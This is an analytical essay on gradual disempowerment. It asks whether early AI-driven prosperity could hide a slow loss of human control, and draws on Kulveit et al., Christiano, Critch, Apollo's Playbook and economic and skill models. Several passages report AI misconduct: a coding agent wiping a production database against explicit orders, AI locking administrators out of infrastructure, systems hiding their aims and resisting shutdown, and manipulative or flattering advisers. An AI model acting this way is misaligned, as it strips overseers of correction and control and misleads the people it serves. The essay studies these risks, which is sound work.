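# Can early prosperity from AI hide a growing loss of human control?

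## What control means and how it could be lost during good times

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control over economies, governments and culture through many small handovers to artificial intelligence, without a sudden takeover or a plan by any AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept, and CBS News covered it for a general audience in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Part of the worry is that AI could make people richer and better served in the same years in which they lose the ability to steer their institutions, and that the good times could keep them from noticing until it is too late to act.

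An imaginary tax office that rules on disputed returns buys an AI system to draft its rulings. In the first year, officials check every draft. The drafts are good, waiting times fall from months to days, taxpayers with the same facts start getting the same answer, and fewer people appeal. By the fourth year, officials only glance at most drafts before signing them, because they almost never find a mistake. The officials who used to write rulings retire, and the office reasonably decides not to replace them. Every figure the office publishes improves each year for ten years. But when parliament decides in the tenth year that it wants to treat people who care for a sick relative more generously, nobody in the office knows how the system weighs such cases, so nobody can say what the change would do. The staff also could not clear a week's disputes without the system.

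### Control and formal authority

On paper, the office still has control. The minister can order the system off tomorrow, and each ruling carries an official's name. That is formal authority, the legal right to decide. Human control is more demanding. It is the practical ability of people, through their institutions, to set aims, challenge decisions and change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction. An organisation may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines and still find it very hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component, a standard that no human bureaucracy meets either.

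Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not foregone conclusions. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, because the sun rises regardless of what people do. Similarly, if refunds, roads and medicines arrive whatever a population does, that population is well served, but its prosperity is not evidence that it is in control.

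In their account, achieving goals takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with obstacles. In its tenth year, the tax office has trouble with both sensing and intervening. Its officials can see waiting times but not the reasons for a ruling, and if they switched the system off, they would have no staff to act with. Parliament can still set the goal, because it knows what it wants for carers.

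Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. A taxpayer with a disputed bill lost some control when the last official who could explain a ruling left, even if the minister still gets the revenue she planned for. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. In the tax office, the staff have become less able over time, although the system has gained no new powers since its first year.

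Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on the difference between explicit and implicit influence over institutions. Explicit influence means deliberate acts such as voting, regulating, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from institutions needing people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to pay for schools whether or not anyone votes on it. In the tax office, the staff held some of this implicit influence. An official who found a rule cruel could interpret it kindly, apply it slowly, or refuse to apply it and tell a newspaper why, and a few hundred officials doing so would be a problem for any minister. That check disappeared when the staff retired, and because no law had created it, no repeal marked its loss. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because they have never seen a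 society without it.

### Ceding, dependence and lock-in

Ceding a decision means letting an AI system settle a matter in practice, whether or not a person signs it off. The tax office never chose to do this, but it happened as fast as officials stopped checking. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the general point that an AI that can only give advice gains influence over outcomes as fast as its user stops questioning the advice. Testing before launch whether any single answer could be dangerous therefore reveals little, because the user's trust keeps changing afterwards.

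People do stop checking, often for ordinary reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. The experiment covers one small task and isn't evidence of how tax officials with a career at stake would behave, but it does show how people can come to sign off on AI work without checking it carefully.

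Handing decisions to AI is often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, treats deference to an AI as neither disempowering nor a problem in itself. If the tax office used AI only to check the arithmetic on returns, it could stop using the tool and lose nothing but speed. This kind of delegation doesn't reduce human control because people can withdraw it. Sienicki and Sienicki also use reversibility as the test. They argue that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the terms, and that the grave concern begins only when those ways are permanently lost.

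Dependence is a state in which withdrawing AI would cause greater losses than those in charge are willing or able to bear. It is partly a political matter, since one minister may refuse losses that the next would accept. Dependence is not always a mistake. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the term "governable dependence" for the kind that people can observe, that suits the role, and that preserves the human capacities the role still needs, such as contesting a result or recovering from a failure. The paper does not specify which capacities those are, and deciding that is the hard part of applying the term to a tax office.

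Lock-in is a state that has become too expensive, too harmful or impossible to leave, even if people want to. The office in its tenth year depends on the system but is probably not locked in. It could hire and train new staff, let them decide a tenth of the cases by hand, and end its dependence after some years, though at great expense. It would be locked in if parliament had meanwhile rewritten the tax code so that only the system could apply it, and nobody was left who could teach the trainees.

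### A slow loss and a sudden one

Most writing on AI and loss of control has been about a very capable system, or several acting together, outmanoeuvring the people meant to oversee it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the active kind. In the passive kind, broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. The report's chapter on loss of control covers the passive kind only in a footnote, with partial treatment elsewhere. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They excluded passive and delegated pathways, so their verdict neither supports nor weakens the case for a slow loss of control through over-reliance.

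A sudden takeover and a slow loss of control need different evidence, because only the takeover requires an AI system that works against its overseers and can beat them. Kulveit and colleagues hold that in a slow loss, each system could follow its local instructions faithfully while institutions as a whole drift away from what people want. A slow loss also has no single moment to look for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, contrasts the view that loss is a matter of degree with the older literature, which treated control as something humans either have or have lost.

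A slow loss of control could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Good times can hide only the relative sort, because people notice when they cannot buy food. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with "substantial economic growth and apparent prosperity, potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". More generally, masking means that the measures people watch, such as income and service quality, improve while human control declines. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, whose citizens find it harder and harder to influence any of it.

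The word "potentially" is an important qualifier, because the sentence does not specify whom the prosperity would mislead or for how long. People also often complain about who runs their economy even when it is growing, so the idea that prosperity would hide a loss of control is still a conjecture.

### Where a slow loss falls on the scale

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to grade loss of control in their "Loss of Control Playbook" (November 2025). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic damage as a stand-in for both.

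This analysis distinguishes three grades of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm or nuisance but is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold taken from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Examples include an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this grade, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports before humans pull the systems offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are in this grade, and all end in human extinction.

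This graph has no place for the tax office's loss of control. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", but their method would not have captured it well anyway, because it measures economic damage and the office's loss of control has so far saved money. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. A slow loss of control in its early years belongs in the corner for low severity and high persistence, since it has done little harm so far but would be very hard to undo. Stix and colleagues list scenarios where the two measures differ among their open questions, along with how to quantify disempowerment that stops short of extinction.

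Other parts of the Playbook come closer. It says loss of control can be a "creeping problem", because it may be difficult to say when control was lost. It also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Until then, the loss is "suspended". This describes the tax office in its tenth year fairly well, except that the Playbook's trigger is a malfunction, either misaligned goals or a plain fault, and the Playbook treats loss of control as implausible without one. Nothing in the tax office malfunctions, so if the slow loss is real, systems that work as intended can cause it.

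### The five links

The claim that early prosperity could hide a growing loss of control is a chain of five claims. Each can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist for any such chain.

1. Gains come early and reach many people. Flat incomes and services through years of heavy AI use would count against this, and so would gains that went almost wholly to the owners of AI companies. There would then be few good times for a loss to hide behind.

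2. Gains build support for ceding decisions. It would count against this link if people who had benefited from AI were no readier than others to let it settle matters, or if they enjoyed the benefits and grew more protective of the decisions. Use that rises along with satisfaction is weak support, because people can like a tool and still want the last word.

3. Ceding weakens the ability to take decisions back. The clearest evidence against it would be organisations that relied on AI for years, switched it off, and went back to human work at modest cost. Staff who kept their skills without special effort would also count against it.

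4. Watched measures keep improving. This fails if income or service quality falls as control declines, so that the trouble shows in the ordinary figures. It also fails if people watch control itself, for instance by counting the rulings that an official can explain. Some measures are ambiguous: fewer appeals in the tax office may mean better rulings, or taxpayers who see no point in appealing.

5. When the loss shows, it is too late to reverse. A society that noticed late and still recovered control at a bearable price would count against this. The link is also the hardest to confirm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover over some finite period does not establish that recovery is impossible.

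The probability that all five steps happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each step had an 80% chance given the steps before it, the probability of all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that a sequence of events can be less likely than not even when each step is likely.

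The problem to expect also depends on which link fails. If the measures people watch get worse, they can see that they are losing control and fight about it. If they can still regain control late, they have made a serious mistake but can correct it. If the gains from AI don't build support for ceding decisions, people may still lose control because firms and states feel they must keep up with their rivals, but prosperity would have little to do with it.

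## The argument that economic gains lead people to cede decisions

Most writers who expect a slow loss of human control argue that it happens because whoever hands a decision to AI benefits from doing so. They disagree about how everyone else fares in the meantime. In most accounts people get richer for years, but in one, life gets visibly worse long before the end, so there would be little prosperity to hide the loss of control.

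### Where the argument comes from

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can easily count reported crimes, but not the crimes it has prevented. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well, so Christiano expects it to make people far better at improving measurements than at achieving the goals behind them. A police force using it might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Christiano draws a similar distinction between wealth on paper and effective control over resources. In his scenario, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but advisers eventually surround them and manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

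He expects that people will at first notice such failures and fix them with better measures and bans on the worst abuses. Later the fixes become too complicated for humans to reason about, so people leave those to trial and error too. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many vaguely sense it, but their demands for reform are badly aimed, and intellectuals can't agree on whether the situation is bad, partly because "people really will be getting richer for a while".

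Christiano also remarks that appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the whole system pursues, which gives a reason why prosperity would mask a loss of control. If the tax office from the previous section rewarded its system for a low number of appeals, the system might settle on wording that discourages people from appealing. The loss of control would then cause the published figure to improve, rather than merely coincide with the improvement.

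Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, emphasised competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software to advise managers and discover that it can do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages, and the public gets plenty of very cheap goods.

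The cheap goods also protect the companies from US antitrust cases, which largely depend on whether consumers are worse off. These consumers are better off, so nobody can make a case against the companies. Their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

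No such web exists, but companies that build AI now expect parts of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become "agent-only" where AI agents are faster or cheaper. Anthropic sells such agents, so its prediction is evidence only of what the industry expects.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow path, an "accumulative" hypothesis in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. But the world in her main scenario, set in 2040, is not prospering. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth, and fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.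 Anyone watching incomes or services would have had years of warning, so the scenario doesn't support the claim that the measures people watch keep improving. It is more relevant to whether people could recover, because in her account each disruption leaves institutions less able to absorb the next.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues combined many of these ideas in January 2025. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a version that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view, and this one rests on reasoning and historical examples, with no new data. The argument has six claims:

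1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way through explicit influence, such as voting, and through implicit influence, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both sorts of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
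4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can make it harder to keep the others in line.
6. If many of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

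Kulveit and colleagues don't mention prosperity in any of the six claims. They introduce it later, when they describe what relative disempowerment would look like. Their argument relies mostly on competition and less on contentment.

### One full cycle

Imagine a supermarket chain in a country where a manager must by law approve every decision to drop a supplier. The chain gives an AI system control of its prices and orders. The system adjusts thousands of prices an hour and wastes less food than the human buyers did, and the chain cuts its prices by 3%. Kulveit and colleagues list reasons to expect gains like this. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. The system also doesn't tire, and the company doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage, meet safety standards for it or make social security contributions.

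When one retail chain hands its buying to AI, a rival whose buyers still read every contract may start to lose shoppers. The rival's director may think human buyers are better in the long run, but she has to survive the next two years, so she installs a similar system. A problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that early adopters experience success rather than disempowerment, and that their success leads competitors to follow. Later, a board that overrules its AI may see the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better.

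Meanwhile, young people stop training as buyers. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to teach it, even before AI can do it. This is one way ceding decisions could make people less able to take them back.

Both chains now have more money and a shared interest in ending the approval rule, which slows their systems down. They fund a trade association to lobby against it, and they publicise their part in making bread cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Critch takes the idea much further in one of his stories, where automated organisations build free homes fast enough to house about a billion people within their children's lifetimes. They also give many existing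 homeowners cars, yachts or new houses so that they won't press for regulation. Governments are slow to respond because, unlike a pandemic, the organisations appear to be doing good.

The government then drops the approval rule, partly because voters like the prices and partly because a neighbouring country has already dropped its own. In another of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules boom, and strict countries either loosen theirs or "fall behind in significance". With the rule gone, the chains' systems can drop suppliers without anyone's approval. Suppliers have minutes to respond to a new offer, so they buy AI systems too, and the cycle repeats with more decisions already ceded. The next safeguard is also harder to keep. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices.

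In this cycle, companies cede decisions to AI because they fear their rivals, and the public goes along because prices fall. Only the public's motive fits the claim that economic gains build support for ceding decisions, so evidence that companies feel forced to use AI doesn't support that claim.

### Why no AI needs to seek power

Every decision in the supermarket story had a human reason, and the AI systems only did what their owners asked. The first chain wanted profits, the rival's director wanted to survive, the minister wanted growth and the shoppers wanted cheap bread.

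Critch compares this kind of process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He tells one version of his story in which managers are automated first, another in which engineers are, and a third in which banks automate themselves. All three end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. So correcting or switching off one AI system may change little, since another company's system can take its place. Critch thinks people should also try to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

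Only part of the story works without misbehaving AI. The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence and behave well until they no longer need to. In Critch's stories, even the companies' boards don't understand the companies' objectives, and by the end the companies have defended themselves against any attempt at a shutdown. Obedient systems are enough to explain how people could come to depend on AI, but they are not enough to explain the human extinction at the end of Critch's stories.

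### Sharing the wealth through the state

If people lose their jobs to AI, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off but argue that it moves the problem elsewhere, an effect they call "shifting the burden".

Suppose a nurse pays a third of her salary in tax. The government needs her money and her work, and she and her colleagues can strike. If AI takes over nursing and the government pays her the same income, she is no poorer, but the government no longer needs her money or her work, and she depends on a payment that it could reduce. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people in her position have lost their economic influence over the state, and that the state has gained economic leverage over them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose record a later section covers.

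The same thing can happen with other remedies. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains power over what they see and hear. If they give voters more direct power over the state to keep it in check, the state's decisions become more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating the voters.

This argument doesn't justify leaving the nurse without an income. She loses her bargaining power when AI takes over her work, whether or not the state pays her afterwards, and without the payment she would also be poor. The claim is only that the payment doesn't restore her influence. Even that may be too strong, because pensioners in many democracies live largely on state payments and politicians still compete hard for their votes. But those states need most other adults to work and pay tax, so pensioners don't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody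 to do so.

### What follows by logic and what needs evidence

Some steps of the argument are deductions. If a government pays for schools only because it needs educated workers, it has no reason to keep paying once it stops needing them. If companies that cede decisions to AI keep growing faster than those that don't, they will end up with most of the market.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that most of the alignment between states and their citizens comes from the state's need for people. This empirical claim is hard to test, since no society has yet run without human work. If laws, habits and elections account for most of the alignment instead, removing the need for workers would do much less damage.

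Deduction alone also can't establish the part of the third claim that predicts explicit influence, such as voting, would weaken. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so something other than job loss would have to make voting less effective. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could become too complex for citizens to criticise, that AI could help states stop protests before they start, and that governments would lose less by taking rights away. These forecasts are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

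It is also unclear whether companies gain more by ceding decisions to AI than by merely using it. The supermarket might get most of its savings from a system that suggests prices while a buyer makes the final decision. In that case, competition would push companies to buy AI but not to give up control. The difference probably varies a lot by task, since human review would reduce the gains only slightly when choosing next year's suppliers but greatly in trades that take milliseconds.

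The tobacco example shows that a rich industry can influence governments and public opinion, but not that it usually succeeds. Evidence is also needed on how much gains from AI make the public more willing to accept AI's decisions, and on whether people could reverse the result.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

People could lose their jobs to AI and still own the companies that use it. They would then live on the income from their property, as landed gentry did, and could give orders to the AI systems that produced it.

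Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that the landed gentry is a bad precedent for anyone hoping to keep power. Landowning aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, at a time when railways, canals and factories needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries, they had at most a minor role. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English aristocracy as an example of this decline.

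Millidge gives several reasons for the decline. Factories were a new form of capital with much higher returns than land, and most of the growth came from new companies, which made it hard for landowners to buy a share in everything. Landowners also knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not to an industrialist, so they couldn't charge enough rent to capture the profits.

A numerical example illustrates his argument about dilution. Suppose the original owners' share of all wealth falls by 1% in each round of growth because newcomers capture some of the gains. After 69 rounds, their share has halved. But if the economy also grows by 10% per round, they are by then more than 350 times as rich as when they started. This is relative disempowerment, because they lose importance even as they grow richer in every round.

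But those who overtook the aristocrats were also human. For humanity as a whole to lose its share in this way, AI systems would need to own property, and as a reader objected in a comment on the forum LessWrong, the present system gives them no property rights. Millidge's argument about managers doesn't require AI systems to own anything. Shareholders know much less about a company than the people who run it, and someone who owns a little of a thousand companies has little reason to watch any one of them. If AI systems ran those companies faster than any shareholder could follow, people could still own everything but control very little of it. Millidge thinks the practical point of no return could come long before the owners lose their wealth.

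Another reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Some are, but they no longer govern, which fits Millidge's point. A third reader noted that the aristocrats were individuals, many of whom probably gained from industrial reforms, and some of whom became industrialists. This would explain how a class can give up its power without being deceived, as each member accepts changes that benefit them personally. The reader gave no figures on how many did so.

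Two of Millidge's other views make the loss look less final. He expects the change to take many decades or even centuries, and he expects human political power to outlast human economic power, which would leave time to correct course. He also sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that pursue their own long-term aims when companies could build ones that follow human wishes. A LessWrong reader countered that agents able to pursue long-term goals would be worth more, just as employees with that ability are.

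### Would loyal AI advisers warn people?

If AI advisers were truly loyal to the people they advise, owners could use them to monitor managers. One LessWrong reader compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats had the same share of the industrialists and workers as they had of the capital, and all those industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them. The 80,000 Hours profile makes a similar argument against worrying, which is that advanced AI could help people with this danger if they avoid the others AI poses.

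Advice alone would not have stopped the supermarket cycle. Suppose the rival's director asks a perfectly honest adviser whether to install the system. It tells her that if she does, her company will be unable to run without the system within five years, and that if she doesn't, she will lose a third of her customers within two years. She understands the risk but installs the system because she has no way to make her competitors hold back too. An adviser loyal to the company might even help it lobby against the approval rule.

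The objection is much stronger against the idea that prosperity would hide the loss. If millions of citizens had advisers that told them how much control they were losing, good income figures would not hide the loss for long. Loyal advisers could also help people organise. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, and tools for collective bargaining.

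Much therefore depends on whether people get honest advisers or ones that tell them what they want to hear, like those around Christiano's investors. A company that sells advice may earn more by satisfying its customers than by worrying them, and customers who have stopped checking the advice can't easily tell whether it is honest or merely pleasing. This is a reason to doubt that people will get honest advisers, but it doesn't prove that nobody will build them.

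### Could richer societies pay for more oversight?

Economic growth could also pay for inspectors, courts and independent experts. A country four times as rich could spend four times as much on overseeing AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI work may become too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. If the number of automated decisions grew a hundredfold and the number of inspectors fourfold, the share of decisions that inspectors could check would fall by a factor of 25.

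But inspectors don't have to check everything. Auditors learn a lot about a company from a small sample of its transactions, if they understand them. AI could also do part of the checking, although people would then have to oversee that AI. So the number of decisions is probably a smaller obstacle than their complexity.

Competition is the other obstacle. A company that can afford a hundred human reviewers can still lose customers to a rival that has none. Rules that apply to every company solve this, which is why airlines can compete fiercely on price and still follow expensive safety rules. The problem is harder to solve between countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to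 be mostly stopgaps, and also call for measuring that influence and strengthening democratic institutions.

Airline passengers, however, can see a crash. Voters are more likely to pay for oversight when they know something is wrong, so greater wealth will help less if the loss of control is hidden.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broadest criticism. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He considers their scenarios unlikely because they treat people as onlookers who neither reflect on what is happening to them nor organise against it.

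Jedlička points out that people have repeatedly organised to resist disruptive technologies. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise than the Luddites, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to get it back.

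People could even start to resist before the harm occurs. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction that humanity will lose control could then help prevent that loss by persuading people to act against it.

Jedlička's charge that the scenarios contain no restraining feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the slow path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she writes of a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and they think people can still intervene. But they argue that AI would weaken these forms of resistance, since a company can't lose much from a strike by workers it doesn't need. Jedlička is right that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues explain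 how strong resistance would have to be to succeed, or under what conditions it would. They don't account for changes like the one in tobacco policy, where the industry's campaign worked for decades before many governments taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, with its stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections, may absorb job losses better than the United States. Countries that kept more human control would give others a working alternative for comparison. Christiano and Critch expect such countries to fall behind. Who is right depends mainly on how much growth a country gives up by keeping people in charge, which none of them estimates.

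The Luddites and Swing rioters in Jedlička's historical examples were fighting for their livelihoods, and the Hollywood writers were worried about theirs. These cases suggest that many others would fight if the gains from AI went mostly to a few owners. They are weaker evidence about people whose incomes are rising, who might have to object to losing control while they enjoy the results. Public opinion about AI, covered in a later section, is better evidence about them. Jedlička thinks the workers and businesses that live off AI could form a powerful bloc in its defence, in which case the gains would build support for ceding decisions. He finds it equally plausible that people who lose their jobs or autonomy would organise against it.

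Christiano also warns that if people handle small AI failures well, they may never experience the medium-sized failure that would have prompted them to act on the larger danger. Correcting each error can therefore leave the overall trend unchanged.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the scenarios of gradual loss of control for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. A late revolt's chance of winning back control would depend on what the state still needed from the people revolting. Soldiers and police officers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with automated forces would no longer need their cooperation.

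## Mathematical models of short-term gain and long-term loss

Unlike a verbal argument, a mathematical model can establish whether one process could make people better off for years and then leave them worse off, and how fast it would have to run, if the model's assumptions hold. In some models, wages rise until most work has been automated and then collapse. In others, AI improves people's results while eroding their underlying skills. None of these models includes parliaments, courts or voting, so their implications for human control are indirect.

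### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, studied what would happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task humans can. They treat all work as a collection of small tasks that differ in complexity, measured by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity limit that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks and can't easily replace one with another, just as a restaurant can't make up for a lack of waiters by cooking more food.

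An economy might have ten units of capital, such as computers and robots, for each unit of labour. When machines can do half the tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 units of capital, and each task left to people gets two units of labour. Human work is the bottleneck, so an extra worker is worth much more than an extra machine. As machines become able to do more tasks, the economy can spread its plentiful capital across them. This makes it more productive and raises the value of the work only people can do. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, every task gets 11 units of either capital or labour, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

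Korinek and Suh illustrate this economy for tasks that are especially hard to substitute. If the wage without automation is 1, their formula gives a wage of about 2.4 when machines can do half the tasks and a peak of about 6.8 when they can do 82%. At 91%, the wage is back to 1, down 85% from its peak, even though machines still can't do 9% of the tasks. Total output rises by about a third over the same range.

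This example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and more machines make human work relatively scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever, provided automation isn't too fast.

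How fast automation can proceed before wages fall depends on the model's parameters. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep rising if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18% a year. Up to a point, faster automation makes wages grow faster. If the share shrinks by 1% a year, wages eventually grow by 2% a year, and if it shrinks by 9%, they grow by 18%. At 15%, wages grow by only 6% because investment can't keep up. Above 18%, wages fall to the level of the return on capital and stay there. In the simulations, that level is 0.5, compared with a starting wage of about 1.4.

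Korinek and Suh also simulated scenarios in which AI reaches full automation. When this takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before the end, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Wages also collapse in a scenario where AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, though they start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. If such a resource earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

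The model supports the idea that gains can come early, but not that the loss would be hard to see. National income would keep rising as wages collapsed, but people would notice an 85% pay cut unless they owned enough capital to get richer anyway. Korinek and Suh's main model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the machines, so it can't show how many real people would be in that position. If ownership were broad, people could lose their bargaining power as workers while their total incomes rose. With ownership as unequal as it is in most countries, many would have an obvious reason to protest.

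### Skill and reliance on AI

A loss of skill is easier to miss than a loss of pay. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models someone who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. In the imaginary tax office, this could be an official who drafts rulings. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. She delegates a share p of her drafts to an AI system whose skill, a, is fixed. The expected loss on a draft, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible performance, is (1 − s)² if she writes it and (1 − a)² if the AI does.

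Two equations describe how her skill and her reliance on AI change over time:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − c·p·s]

dp/dt = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the equation for skill, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. She learns only from drafts she writes herself, and she learns more when she has more mistakes to correct. The term c·p·s represents forgetting, which increases with the share she delegates, and c sets its strength. In the equation for delegation, the square brackets contain her loss minus the AI's. She delegates more when the AI does better work than she does and less when it does worse, and the constant k sets how quickly she responds. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

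Huang and Vishnoi's default case starts with an AI skill of 0.5, a human skill of 0.4 and 30% of tasks delegated, with k = 3 and c = 2. If the official wrote everything herself, her expected loss would be 0.6², or 0.36. The AI's would be 0.5², or 0.25. With 30% of drafts delegated, her average loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327, so her results improve immediately.

Her skill also improves at first. The learning term is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the forgetting term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, so skill rises at a rate of 0.24 × 0.18, or about 0.04 per unit of time. But delegation rises at about 0.07, because the AI is still better than she is. A numerical solution of the equations gives the rest of the path:

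| Time | Share delegated | Official's skill | Loss with AI | Loss if AI were withdrawn | Loss of a colleague who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.327 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.43 | 0.293 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.311 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.11 | 0.251 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Long run | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

Huang and Vishnoi plot the same case as their example of short-run gains and long-run losses, and the calculated path shows both. A colleague who starts with the same skill and never uses AI overtakes the official after about 0.26 units of time. In the long run, the colleague makes no errors, while the official's loss stays at 0.25, the same as the AI's.

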